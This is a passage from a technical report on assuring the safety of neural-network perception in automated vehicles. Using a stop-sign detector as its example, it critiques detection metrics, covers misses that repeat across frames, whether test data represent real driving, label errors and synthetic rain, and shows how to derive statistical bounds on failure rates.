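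Averaging over classes can also hide a very low score for one class. The example data contain 43 classes of sign. If 42 of them scored 0.92 and stop signs scored 0.10, the mean would still be just above 0.90. MLR1 mentions only stop signs, so Hawkins presumably means the score for that class alone, but a reviewer should confirm this. *LFA* (2026), which trains a monitor to recognise when a detector has failed, avoids mAP because averaging can hide failures. It marks a frame as an error if the detector missed even one object in it.

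SR1 also has a weakness because it counts frames, and the camera takes more frames of a sign when the car is slow or stationary. If the car queues for a minute in plain view of the sign, a camera running at 10 frames per second adds 600 easy frames. The detector could then miss the first 30 frames of the approach and still score 95%. At 50 km/h, the car travels about 42 metres in those 3 seconds.

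SR3 sets a limit in metres, whereas IoU compares boxes in an image. Hawkins asks the team to show that a box whose IoU is too low would also break the 1.2-metre limit. The argument needs the reverse, that a box with an acceptable IoU keeps within the limit. That can easily be false. Through a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sign 0.75 metres wide appears 10 pixels wide at a distance of 75 metres. A predicted box of 9 by 9 pixels inside the true one has an IoU of 0.81, well above 0.5, but software that estimated distance from box size would place the sign at 83 metres, about eight metres too far away.

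SR2 can be read in two ways. Hawkins almost certainly means that the network must correctly report nothing in more than 99% of the frames without a sign. Read literally, though, SR2 only rules out a false detection rate above 99%, so a network that reported a nonexistent sign in 98 of every 100 such frames would pass. A requirement should not leave a supplier and a car maker room to argue about which reading applies. MLR2 is also ambiguous, because "over" the ranges could mean on average or in every combination of conditions.

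Hawkins says the team must justify the threshold of 0.90 against all three safety requirements. It would be simpler to measure SR1 to SR3 directly on labelled video and keep mAP for comparing versions during development.

### Ten frames of the same sign

A detector that meets SR1 exactly may still be unsafe if its misses tend to occur together. Suppose the car stops if the network detects the sign in at least one of ten successive frames, and the network misses the sign in 5% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the sign in all ten frames is 0.05^10, or about 1 in 10^13. If the misses always coincide, so that the network detects a given sign in every frame or in none, the chance is 1 in 20.

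Real detectors fall in between. The table compares several cases, all with a 5% miss rate per frame, against the target of one missed sign in 500.

| How the misses are related | Chance of missing all ten frames | Meets 1 in 500? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 10^13 | yes |
| After a miss, the next frame is a miss half the time | about 1 in 10,000 | yes |
| One sign in 100 is never detected; other misses are independent | about 1 in 100 | no |
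| After a miss, the next frame is a miss 90% of the time | about 1 in 50 | no |
| Always coincide | 1 in 20 | no |

The fleet of 1,000 cars that each pass 20 stop signs a day would miss one sign in more than a million years under the first row and 1,000 signs every day under the last, and SR1 does not distinguish between these cases.

Misses in consecutive frames are likely to be dependent, because a faded sign is just as faded a tenth of a second later, and a branch that hides it in one frame usually hides it in the next. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) found that a detector using both camera and lidar (a laser scanner) missed a vehicle directly ahead for 38 frames in a row, or about 19 seconds. This detector missed about 40% of cars per frame. If misses were independent at that rate, 38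 in a row would occur only about once in 10^15 attempts. Some of these misses may be less serious than they sound, since Kaul and colleagues also count a car as missed if the detector places it more than two metres from its true position.

Losing track of an object for one long interval may also matter more than the average error over the same period, and a miss rate per frame shows only the average. For this reason, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, replaced the perception part of the Apollo driving software with a model that hid the vehicle ahead at random and let them set the share of time it was visible separately from the average length of each gap.

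*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) extends the calculation from single frames to a whole encounter. In its example, a car approaches a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h, using a lidar detector that runs at 10 frames per second. The tracking software drops an object after nine consecutive misses, and a crash becomes possible after about five more frames without braking. The dangerous pattern is therefore at least 14 misses in an approach of up to 55 frames.

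They measured a miss rate of 5.2% in ordinary scenes and 4.5% in crowded ones, added a margin for sampling error and assumed independence. This gave the dangerous pattern a chance of about 1 in 100,000 in ordinary scenes and 1 in 500 in crowded ones, or about 1 in 10,000 overall. Crowded scenes account for nearly nine tenths of the total, despite their lower measured miss rate, because only 67 test frames showed them, which made their margin wide.

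The final bound for this hazard is 2.2 × 10^-7 per frame, which at 40 km/h allows about one crash every 5,000 kilometres. Salay and colleagues made very cautious assumptions, for instance that a stopped car waits at every intersection, so the true rate could be much lower. But they also assumed that misses in successive frames are independent, which leads them to underestimate the risk. They acknowledge that this assumption suits typical cars but fails for unusual ones, because a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it.

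One way for a requirement to deal with dependence between frames is to count encounters: "In at least 499 of 500 approaches, the detector reports the sign in five of ten successive frames before the car is within 60 metres." The test results then include the effect of any dependence, but each approach yields one result instead of a hundred. Requiring five detections also reduces false alarms. If the car stopped after a single detection, a false detection rate of 1% per frame would produce a phantom sign in nearly 10% of ten-frame windows, assuming independent errors.

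The other way is to keep the requirement per frame and add a limit on the dependence between frames. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) does something similar for robots that rely on a vision-language model. It reserves part of the permitted risk for situations in which the model cannot detect hazards reliably, and uses a conservative detection rate elsewhere to allow for correlation over time. For the stop-sign detector, a team could allow 1 sign in 1,000 to be undetectable and another 1 in 1,000 to be missed through chance failures in successive frames, which add up to the permitted 1 in 500. The team would need evidence for both figures.

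### Weighting errors by their effect on safety

SR1 is at least limited to nearby signs on the car's own path. Translating it into mAP removes that limit, because mAP counts a missed sign in a side street the same as one directly ahead. Several groups have proposed scores that give more weight to dangerous errors.

Some safety metrics use distance and time. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) weights detections by how far away the object is, whether its path could lead to a collision and how early the detector finds it. *EPSM* (2025) combines the time left before a collision with how severe the collision would be.

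Kaul and colleagues convert each error into braking. For a missed object that is standing still, the deceleration the car needs is

a = v² / (2 × (R − v × t))

where v is the car's speed, R the distance and t the reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. The same formula works for a stop line. A car at 50 km/h that first notices the sign at 80 metres needs 1.3 m/s², which is gentle. At 40 metres it needs 2.7, and at 20 metres 6.1, which is emergency braking. This makes "how late was the detection?" a more useful question than "how many frames did the detector miss?"

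In two large sets of driving data, Kaul and colleagues found that 65% to 93% of errors fell below their thresholds for critical braking or steering. Their method also raises false alarms. It ignores lanes, and in one dataset about 90% of the missed cars it rated critical were not in the driving vehicle's path. They recommend it for finding failures to examine more closely, not for certification.

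Another approach is to count only the perception errors that change the planner's safety decision, as Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) do in *MTBF Model for AVs*. An error counts, for instance, if the true gap to the car ahead is too short but the perceived gap is long enough. They multiply the rate of such errors by the probability of being in a situation where one would cause a collision. They then work backwards from a target of one collision per million hours of highway driving to a permitted perception error rate below 10^-5. The step from missed signs to SR1 needs this kind of derivation. However, their model treats the errors and the dangerous situations as independent, even though heavy rain can both hide the car ahead and lengthen the braking distance.

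Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, give the most direct evidence that the choice of score matters. Their score penalises a predicted box that leaves part of an object uncovered or places it farther away than it is. Its correlation with the collision rate in simulation was 0.925, against 0.699 for mAP. They also retrained an end-to-end driving model to put more weight on the near side of objects. Its collision rate fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, while its standard detection score dropped slightly, from 52.4 to 51.5. A team that selected models by the standard score would have rejected the safer one. The group tested a score it had designed itself, so an independent comparison would be useful, but the result agrees with the arithmetic for stop signs.

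### When no full specification exists

A stop sign is an easy case because traffic regulations define its shape, colour and lettering, but no regulation defines what a pedestrian looks like. The word "pedestrian" has to cover a child in a costume, a person in a wheelchair and someone carrying a mattress, but not a statue or a face on the side of a bus.

In *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues replace the missing definition with a contract. The team states assumptions about the input and guarantees about the output, and claims that whenever the assumptions hold, the network keeps the guarantees with at least a certain probability. For pedestrians, the contract sets a minimum size in pixels, the share of the body that may be hidden, limits on misses and false alarms per frame, and the permitted error in position. Burton and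 colleagues leave the numbers blank. They also require evidence that reaching the target in a test implies keeping the guarantee in use. An mAP of 0.90, for example, does not imply a recall of 95%.

A team can also divide the vague category and set strict requirements only where it is clear what they should be. Feifel's dissertation, *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks*, divides pedestrians by visibility and braking distance, which it puts at 24 metres from 30 km/h and 48 metres from 50 km/h. A separate miss rate for clearly visible people within 24 metres shows failures that an overall score would dilute. But the strict category leaves out people who are mostly hidden, such as a child stepping out from between parked cars. These cases need a separate requirement, which might limit the car's speed beside parked cars instead of applying to the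 network.

Partial requirements are useful too. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) expresses them as logical formulas that a computer can check against recorded output. One example requires the box around a detected car to overlap itself by at least 10% across three frames. A similar rule could require an object to keep its label from one frame to the next, which the software in the Tempe crash would have broken repeatedly. Such rules catch inconsistent detections, but they can't catch a detector that misses a particular person in every frame.

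The people who label the images decide whatever the written requirements leave open. If they draw no box around a person in a wheelchair, a detector can miss that person and still have a measured recall of 100%.

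## Showing that the test data represent operation

A requirement such as "the detector reports the sign in at least 499 of 500 approaches" does not specify which approaches. If the team recorded all 500 on dry afternoons, a pass is weak evidence that the detector will work on a wet night. The claim about test data (G5) therefore needs evidence about the images as well as a good score.

### Two meanings of "representative"

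Test data can represent operation by matching how often conditions occur in operation. For example, if 20% of the stop signs the car encounters are in the dark, then 20% of the stop signs in the data are too. Engineers call a list of such frequencies an operational profile. Data can also represent operation by covering conditions, so that every relevant condition appears often enough to test, even if it is rare in operation. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, calls matched frequencies "representativeness" and covered conditions "completeness".

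One dataset seldom both gives an accurate overall miss rate and reveals problems in rare conditions. Suppose heavy fog affects 0.5% of approaches, and the detector misses 10% of signs in heavy fog and 0.1% otherwise. Of 2,000 approaches matched to real use, about ten would be in heavy fog, and the detector would miss the sign in perhaps one of those. The overall miss rate would be about 0.15%, or 1 in 670, which meets the target of 1 in 500 but gives little sign of the problem in fog. If the team collected equal numbers of approaches at four levels of fog, the problem would be obvious, but the measured overall miss rate would be 2.6%, about 17 times the true rate.

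The team can correct for this by measuring each condition separately and weighting the results:

miss rate in use = sum over all conditions of (share of approaches in that condition × miss rate in that condition)

The team has to get the shares from another source, such as fleet logs or weather records, and errors in them can change the result. If heavy fog affects 2% of approaches instead of 0.5%, the miss rate rises to about 1 in 340, which is too high for the detector to pass. One well-labelled collection is enough only when the team knows the operational profile well. Otherwise, the team should keep two collections, a random sample of ordinary driving to estimate the overall rate and a designed set to examine rare and dangerous conditions.

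Hawkins recommends something in between for the traffic-sign detector. The development data should contain equal numbers of each sign. The verification data should not be balanced by sign, but they include extra images at the extremes of rain, fog and other features. This is a sensible way to look for failures, but an average over such a set doesn't measure performance on British roads or in any particular condition, so a reviewer should ask for the results for each condition.

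### From road conditions to a set of images

For the stop-sign detector, the work could go as follows:

1. Describe the operational design domain (ODD) as features with values. Hawkins uses rain and fog (none, low, medium, high), glare angle (none, 0, 30 and 60 degrees), ambient light (normal, bright, dark), obscuration (none, 10%, 50%) and damage (none, minor, severe).
2. Decide which combinations matter, and record the reason for each exclusion. If the team rules out glare in the dark, it drops 432 of the 1,728 combinations. That would be a mistake if oncoming headlights count as glare.
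3. Collect images, and record the place, time and drive for each. Developers often save effort by labelling only the images on which a network is least certain, a technique called active learning that Houben and colleagues review. It can improve training, but the resulting set no longer has the frequencies of ordinary driving.
4. Label both the signs and the conditions.
5. Count how many different signs the data contain for each combination, and compare the frequencies with the operational profile.
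6. Fill the gaps by driving more, making synthetic images or narrowing the ODD. A car that never drives itself in heavy fog doesn't need test data for heavy fog, but it does need a reliable way to recognise it.
7. Keep the verification data independent throughout, by reserving whole places and drives before development begins.

### Counting combinations

Hawkins requires samples of "each viable combination" of the six features, and few teams could collect real images of all 1,728. Combinatorial coverage is easier to achieve. The team picks a few features, usually two or three, and requires every combination of their values to appear in the data. The remaining features can take any value.

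Rain and fog have 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, and rain and ambient light have 4 × 3 = 12. The six features form 15 pairs of features, which have 183 pairs of values in total. Each image covers 15 of these pairs of values, one for each pair of features, so the team needs surprisingly few conditions to cover all 183.

| What the data must include | Number to cover | Test conditions needed, at best | Example of what may be absent |
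|---|---|---|---|
| Every value | 21 | 4 | Heavy rain in the dark |
| Every pair of values | 183 | about 20 | A half-hidden sign in thick fog in the dark |
| Every triple of values | 847 | 64 | The same scene in heavy rain |
| Every full combination | 1,728 | 1,728 | Snow |

Pairwise coverage works well for ordinary software, where a bug often depends on only one or two settings. It is less likely to work as well for camera images, because several mild difficulties can add up to a failure. Hawkins's example of a challenging case, an obscured sign in fog and low light, combines three features, and a pairwise set of 20 conditions has only about an even chance of including it. Covering every triple is therefore a more reasonable minimum, and the team can add larger combinations that experts worry about. Measuring how often the detector fails on a combination takes many images, since a single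 image shows only that the combination is present in the test data.

A team can also search its existing data for gaps. EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of the MLEAP research project, describes an algorithm that finds the broadest combinations of feature values with fewer examples than a chosen threshold. If the data contain almost no heavy rain, it reports "heavy rain" once instead of listing every narrower combination that includes it. The MLEAP team tried the algorithm on records of 891 *Titanic* passengers, and it found known patterns, such as the small share of survivors who were men (109 of 342). The output depends heavily on the threshold, and the method works only on features that someone has labelled and divided into categories.

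### German signs for British roads

Hawkins's example uses about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign, taken in Germany, for a car that will drive in Britain. The team removes signs that do not apply in Britain, which satisfies the requirement that the data contain only British signs. But the data still include no images of British signs that Germany lacks, so they do not meet another requirement, that every sign in the British regulations appear equally often.

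The difference between countries affects stop signs less than most signs, since both countries use a red octagon with the word STOP. But British traffic keeps left, so signs usually stand on the other side of the road. Flipping the images, a common way to create extra training data, would put the signs on the correct side but reverse the lettering. There was also little research comparing countries. *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany* (2021) found no earlier systematic comparison of how well machines read different sign designs.

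The camera also differs, which Hawkins accepts because the two cameras perform comparably and produce images of the same resolution. But lenses, exposure and mounting height also affect an image, and Houben and colleagues list camera setups among the causes of mismatch between training and use. One could check this directly by mounting both cameras on one car, driving past the same signs, and comparing the detector's misses.

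To balance the classes, the team merges several rare wildlife warnings into one. This is reasonable if the car responds to all of them in the same way, but the team should state that reason, because the detector can score well on the merged class without ever recognising one of the signs in it. *Traffic Signs Detection and Recognition System using Deep Learning* (2020) reduced 43 classes to four for lack of data but kept stop signs as a separate class. A safety team should also keep a separate class for any sign that creates a distinct hazard when missed.

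Hawkins does not name the dataset, but it is almost certainly the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012) say has 51,840 images in 43 classes. If so, the data have two further weaknesses.

The benchmark is meant for classification, so each image is a small crop around one sign. Crops can't show whether a detector finds signs in a whole street scene, as it has to, or how often it reports a sign on an empty road, a rate that SR2 limits. A related German benchmark contains whole scenes, but according to *SMDDFNet* (2025) it has only 900 images, 300 of them for evaluation. *Traffic Signs Detection and Recognition System using Deep Learning* puts stop signs among the classes with just 20 to 60 examples in that set.

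The recognition benchmark is also much less varied than its number of images suggests. It contains 30 images of each physical sign, taken as the car approached, so its 51,840 images show only 1,728 signs, or about 40 for each of the 43 classes. Since rain, fog and damage hardly change during one approach, 40 stop signs could cover only about 2% of the combinations in Hawkins's table, which happen to number 1,728 as well. The benchmark excludes any sign with fewer than 30 images, so it leaves out signs that the camera saw only briefly, such as one that comes into view late from behind a parked lorry. These are among the most important cases for a car that has to stop.

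### The same sign on both sides of a split

Hawkins sets aside 20% of the images in each class for internal testing. The team uses these images to choose between candidate networks, so they are tuning data in this report's terms. Hawkins does not state whether all the images of one sign are in the same set.

If the team picks the 20% for the internal test at random, image by image, almost every sign will have images in both the test and the training data. The chance that all 30 images of a sign go into the training data is 0.8^30, or about 0.1%, so only about two of the 1,728 signs would be absent from the internal test. Each test image would have, on average, 23 images of the same sign in the training data. A network could then do well by memorizing individual signs and their backgrounds, and the team would tend to select the network that memorizes best.

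The benchmark's own split avoids this. According to *Efficient and Low-Footprint Object Classification using Spatial Contrast* (2023), the split takes account of the class and the track, meaning the series of images of one sign. This may not be strict enough for a safety argument, because two signs at the same junction share the same buildings, weather and light. A split by place and by drive is better. If the claim is that the detector works in cities absent from the training data, whole cities should be held out.

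The final verification data offer some protection, because Hawkins has people outside the development team create them. But those people can still photograph the same junctions as the development team. Some verification images are altered versions of existing ones, for example with fog added, and these are not independent if the originals came from the training data. A reviewer should be able to trace every verification image to a place and a date.

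*The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification* (2019) describes a dataset whose training, tuning and test sets have similar proportions of each type of sign, so that rare signs are not under-represented in the smaller sets. The labels of all 10,544 test images are private, which makes it harder for developers to tune a network to the test. However, similar proportions show only that the sets resemble one another, and all three could still differ in the same way from the signs on real roads.

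### Errors in the labels

Wrong labels can make a detector look worse or better than it is. Suppose a test set has 10,000 stop-sign labels, 1% of which mark places with no sign, and a detector misses 1 in 1,000 real signs. If the detector correctly finds nothing at those places, the test will count about 100 extra misses, and the apparent miss rate will rise from 0.1% to about 1.1%.

The opposite error, in which faulty labels hide the detector's misses, is more dangerous. Suppose the detector misses 30 of 10,000 real signs, which is more than the target of 1 in 500 allows. If the labellers overlook 15 of those signs, the test counts only 15 misses and the detector passes. Such shared errors are likely, because a sign deep in a hedge is hard for both people and networks to see.

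GLARE, a dataset of traffic signs in sun glare, has such problems. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) examined its 2,157 images and found that each has a label for only one sign, though many show several. If a detector found the others, each would count as a false alarm. The labelled sign changes between neighbouring frames, and the boxes around one sign differ across three frames while the car is standing still. The glare is mostly in the sky, not on the signs. A team could therefore add these images to its data and mark glare as covered in its coverage table, yet hardly test signs that the sun makes difficult to read.

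Teams can catch some errors by having two people label the same images. Simple agreement is misleading when one answer is much more common, so the usual measure, Cohen's kappa, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two labellers each mark 10% of signs as half hidden, they would agree on 82% of all signs by chance. If they actually agree on 95%, kappa is 0.72, and they still disagree considerably about the half-hidden signs, which matter most.

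Software can also look for suspect labels. The MLEAP team used Cleanlab, which flags an image when a trained network is unusually confident in a different label. On 60,000 images of handwritten digits, it flagged 120 possible label errors. Some were real, such as a 7 labelled as a 4, while others were merely hard to read. When the team replaced its 97% accurate network with a 75% accurate one, the flags mostly showed where the network was weak. On photographs of aircraft damage, the tool flagged three labels, all of them correct, though the team had to include images the network had trained on. Such a tool can direct people to images worth checking, but it can't show that the labels are correct, and it may miss a mistake that the network also makes.

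### Measuring how well the data match

The simplest measurement compares the share of each labelled feature in the data with its share in use, but this can miss important gaps in how features combine. Suppose half of all driving is at night and half is in rain, independently of each other. A test set of half dry nights and half wet days would match both figures but contain no wet nights, which are a quarter of real driving. The team should therefore compare combinations too. It should also count signs or drives instead of frames, because a standard statistical test would treat 30 images of one sign as 30 independent observations.

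Other methods avoid hand-made labels by comparing the images or recordings themselves, usually through the internal numbers that a trained network computes for them. The resulting scores can be unstable. In EASA's project, researchers from Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis compared a small set of voice commands with an exact copy of itself. The score should have been 1.0, but three runs gave 0.85, 0.88 and 0.66, apparently because the network produced different numbers each time for the same recording. The researchers then used three other networks to compare two sets of commands with the same meanings in different words. The average similarity was 86%, 66% or 52%, depending on the network. These sets had only three commands each, so the exact figures mean little, but a score that depends so much on the choice of network is poor evidence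 in a safety argument.

The team also used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most, and plotted each example along the first few. Empty areas in the plot may indicate missing data. PCA showed unexpected gaps in a drone collision avoidance dataset that everyone had assumed was complete. The gaps probably appeared because each feature took only 5 to 41 distinct values, while the team had expected a smoother spread. This was a useful discovery, but simply counting the values would also have led to it.

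A fuller plot does not always mean better data. The project had only 37 photographs of lightning damage to aircraft, and their points were thinly scattered. After the team created many altered copies, the points formed a clear and evenly filled band, although the copies contained no new lightning strikes. PCA also computes its directions from the data, so if no image contains snow, the plot has no empty area to show that snow is missing.

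A trained network's failures can reveal gaps in the data. The team measures the miss rate for each subgroup, such as damaged signs in low light, and collects more data where the rate is high. Slice Tuner, a tool that the MLEAP team reviewed but did not test, does this during training by tracking how quickly the network improves on each subgroup. Its designers do not explain how to form subgroups from unlabelled images, but people can sometimes do so by comparing failures side by side. For example, one of the digits that Cleanlab wrongly questioned was an 8 tilted by about 45 degrees. This suggests tilt as a feature nobody had listed, so it would be worth checking whether the stop-sign data include signs on bent posts.

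After reviewing more than 80 references and trying many of the methods, the MLEAP team concluded that measuring how well a dataset matches real life remains an open challenge. Comparing two datasets is much easier than comparing a dataset with the world, because the latter requires knowing how often things happen there. In a safety argument, these measures are best used to find gaps, and they give much weaker support to a claim that none remain.

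### Synthetic rain and fog

Hawkins's data contain too few images of heavy rain, so the team makes more. It adds fog with simple mathematical models, adds rain and glare with generative AI, and then checks a random sample of the results. The verification data also include altered images where the team could not obtain real ones.

Such images are much easier to justify for training than for verification. Images with unrealistic rain can still be useful for training if they improve the network, but verification images have to make the network fail about as often as real rain would, preferably on the same signs. The MLEAP review found that researchers commonly judge generated images by whether adding them improves a network's score, sometimes along with a visual check for realism. Neither method shows that the images are valid for testing. Houben and colleagues also list getting networks trained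 on synthetic images to work on real ones as a core challenge, which is a reason not to assume that results on either kind of image carry over to the other.

Synthetic rain can be wrong in ways that a person checking samples may miss. If the original photograph shows a dry street, adding streaks does not put reflections on the road, spray behind lorries or drops on the windscreen. The strength of the effect may also have no clear physical meaning. Hawkins's chosen network achieves its required score up to a haze level of 0.5, but a safety engineer needs to know how many metres of visibility that corresponds to.

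A team can test its synthetic rain by photographing 200 signs in dry weather and again in heavy rain, adding synthetic rain to the dry photographs, and running the detector on both wet sets. Suppose the detector misses 10 signs in each set. The rates agree, but the team should also check whether the detector missed the same signs. If only one sign was missed in both sets, the overlap is close to chance, and the synthetic rain does not predict which signs are at risk. The matching rates may then be a coincidence that disappears with the next version of the detector. If eight or nine signs were missed in both, the team has a much better reason to use synthetic rain for conditions similar to those it checked. It would still need real images for the heaviest rain, where it has the least evidence that the simulation is right.

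### Features that nobody listed

All coverage figures depend on the list of features. Hawkins's simplified table, for example, doesn't include snow. A dataset that covered all 1,728 combinations would have 100% coverage. If the team then added snow as a seventh feature with four levels, there would be 6,912 combinations, and the same images would cover 25% of them. Pairwise coverage would fall from 100% to 76%, although neither the data nor the detector had changed.

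Some features are harder to think of than snow. Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* describes an aircraft-detection network that mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. Its training images showed a Robinson R66, whose rotor pylon has a similar triangular shape. An engineer listing the conditions in which aircraft fly would have had little reason to include traffic cones. Researchers found the mistake using methods for explaining the network's output.

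Sometimes the information exists but nobody adds it to the list, as with the jaywalkers that Uber's operators in Tempe routinely met. Interviews with drivers, accident records and reports from earlier tests are therefore worth consulting before anyone counts combinations.

A random sample of ordinary driving gives some protection that a designed set does not, because it includes unlisted features at about the rate they occur on the road. If 1% of stop signs have a troublesome property that nobody has thought of, 2,000 random approaches will contain about 20 of them, and any misses will count towards the measured rate. If the property affects one sign in 10,000, there is an 82% chance that the sample contains none. The example fleet, which passes 20,000 stop signs a day, would still meet two such signs a day on average, so the car needs some way to detect, in operation, things that its test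 data did not include.

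## Inferring a failure rate from test results

Even if the detector finds every stop sign in a representative test, the team can't conclude that it never misses one. A test with no misses only rules out high failure rates, and how low a rate the team can claim depends mainly on the number of independent trials.

### When a test finds no failures

Let p be the probability that the detector misses a sign in one encounter, meaning one approach to one sign. If encounters are independent, the chance of completing n of them without a miss is (1 − p)^n. The team wants n to be large enough that a detector with a miss rate of p or worse would have at most a 5% chance of passing:

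(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so

n ≈ 3 / p

Showing with 95% confidence that a detector misses at most 1 in 500 encounters takes 1,497 test encounters without a miss, and a limit of 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956. The 95% confidence means that a detector with a miss rate above the limit would fail the test at least 95% of the time, not that a detector that passes has a 95% probability of being acceptable.

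A detector that meets the requirement can still fail the test. One that misses 1 sign in 20,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 29,956 encounters without a miss. To have a 90% chance, it would need a miss rate of about 1 in 284,000. The team can instead plan a longer test, with about 47,400 encounters if it allows one miss or about 63,000 if it allows two. It must choose the test length and the number of misses allowed before the test starts, because extending the test after each miss gives a bad detector extra chances to pass.

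### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation allows a catastrophic failure at most once in 10^9 hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 342,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving day and night would need 342 years.

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, nevertheless use 10^-9 in a proposed certification scheme for AI. A regulator sets the permitted failure probability, and the developer shows by sampling that the system meets it. Their example is the camera network of an automatic emergency brake. They plan the sample size with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent results is likely to be from the true rate. To keep the error below t with confidence 1 − α, the developer needs

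n = ln(1/α) / (2t²)

At t = 10^-9 and 99% confidence, this comes to about 2.3 × 10^18 samples. The zero-failure bound requires 4.6 × 10^9 for the same claim, 500 million times fewer. A computer that tested a million images a second would finish the smaller test in 77 minutes and the larger one in about 73,000 years. The bounds differ because Hoeffding's inequality allows for results as variable as coin flips, while results that are almost always successes hardly vary. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is conservative, but at such low rates it is too conservative to be useful for planning.

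The target is a failure rate per hour, but testing on images gives a failure rate per image, so one must be converted before the two are compared. At 10 frames per second, a failure rate of 10^-9 per image would mean one failure in about 28,000 hours.

The scheme uses a method called RoMA to try to reduce the number of samples needed. RoMA makes many small random changes to an image and records the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer each time. It then fits a normal curve to these scores and estimates the failure probability from the tail. It can estimate the probability of failures that never occurred in the test, but the estimate depends on the shape of the tail. In a check on text with typing errors, where the scores often did not follow a normal curve, RoMA's estimates were within 0.17 percentage points of the exact values. That is accurate enough for a failure rate of 5%,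 but an error of that size is 1.7 million times the target rate of 10^-9.

### Trials that are not independent

Thirty frames of one sign are worth much less than thirty signs. A standard formula gives the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would carry about as much information:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the total number of frames, m is the number of frames per encounter, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two frames from the same encounter. With 30 frames per encounter and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 15.5, which would reduce the effective sample size of the German benchmark from 51,840 images to about 3,345.

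The team has to estimate ρ from the pattern of misses, so it cannot estimate ρ from a test with no misses. Counting each encounter as one trial is safer, but encounters may still depend on each other. The example fleet of 1,000 cars would complete 29,956 encounters in a day and a half, all in whatever weather occurred during that time. One of its cars could also reach that number in about four years by passing the same 20 signs every day.

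*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes dependence between trials with two unknown quantities: the chance that a trial fails, and the chance that a trial fails if the previous one failed. If the second is 90%, failures come in runs of ten on average. At the same overall failure rate, these runs begin a tenth as often as independent failures would occur, so a test with no failures has to be ten times as long to support the same claim.

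### Weighting by situation

Weighting the miss rate in each condition by how often the condition occurs also shows where the risk lies. Suppose 95% of encounters are in clear weather, where the detector misses 0.1% of signs, and 5% are in heavy rain, where it misses 5%:

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 5% = 0.095% + 0.25% = 0.345%

Rain causes 72% of the misses. Even if the team eliminated every miss in clear weather, the overall miss rate would be 0.25%, above the target of 0.2%. If the car never drove itself in heavy rain, the rate would be 0.1% with no change to the detector.

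A team should therefore test more in rain than its 5% share of driving suggests. The overall estimate is most precise when the number of tests in each situation is proportional to the situation's share of driving multiplied by √(q(1 − q)), where q is the miss rate there. This puts about 27% of the tests in rain and needs about half as many tests as a proportional sample to reach the same precision. The team has to guess the miss rates beforehand, but a rough guess is usually enough.

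The same issue affects a test with no misses. If 5% of the 29,956 encounters took place in heavy rain, those 1,498 trials support no claim stronger than 1 miss in 500 for heavy rain.

### Dividing the input space into cells

Treating all heavy rain alike is crude. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, divide the space of possible inputs much more finely, into small cells. Their reliability model estimates the probability that a classifier gets the next random input wrong:

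failure probability = sum over all cells of (probability that the next input falls in the cell × failure rate within the cell)

They demonstrate it on a network that sorts points in a square into two classes. The square is one unit wide, and the method has four steps:

1. Choose the size of the cells. All inputs in a cell should have the same correct label, so the cells have to be small compared with the distance between points of different classes. From the data, Dong and colleagues estimated a limit of 0.004013 and chose cells 0.004 wide, which makes 62,500 cells.
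2. Estimate the operational profile. They used kernel density estimation, which places a small smooth hump on every known data point and adds up the humps.
3. Estimate the failure rate in each cell. They drew random points in the cell and counted the network's errors, taking the correct label from the known points there. If a cell contained points with different labels, they assumed that the network always fails in it. If it contained no known points, they took the network's own majority answer as correct.
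4. Combine the cells, and use the uncertainty in both estimates to calculate an upper limit.

The model gave a failure probability of 0.49%, although the network had misclassified 1.8% of the test points. In a second example with sparser data, the model gave 0.83% and the network had misclassified 8.0%. Dong and colleagues attribute the gap to the network's robustness to small changes. But the model assumes that the data represent real use, and if the test points do too, their error rate is a direct estimate of the failure probability. An estimate about a tenth as large, as in the second example, is then hard to believe. The empty cells are a likely cause, because the model treats the network's majority answer there as correct and so counts consistent errors as successes.

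The published upper limits are also doubtful. For the first example, the limit is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. The published formula gives that limit only if the figures listed as variances are really standard deviations. If they are variances, the limit should be about 0.88%.

Images require too many cells to manage. Even with only two brightness ranges per pixel, grey images of 30 by 30 pixels would give 2^900 cells. Dong and colleagues therefore train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and rebuilds it from them. They estimate the operational profile in this compressed space, which has 8 or 16 dimensions. They then turn points from the space back into images and test small changes around a random sample of them. Testing the changes around one image took 0.43 seconds for handwritten digits and 6.74 seconds for small colour photographs.

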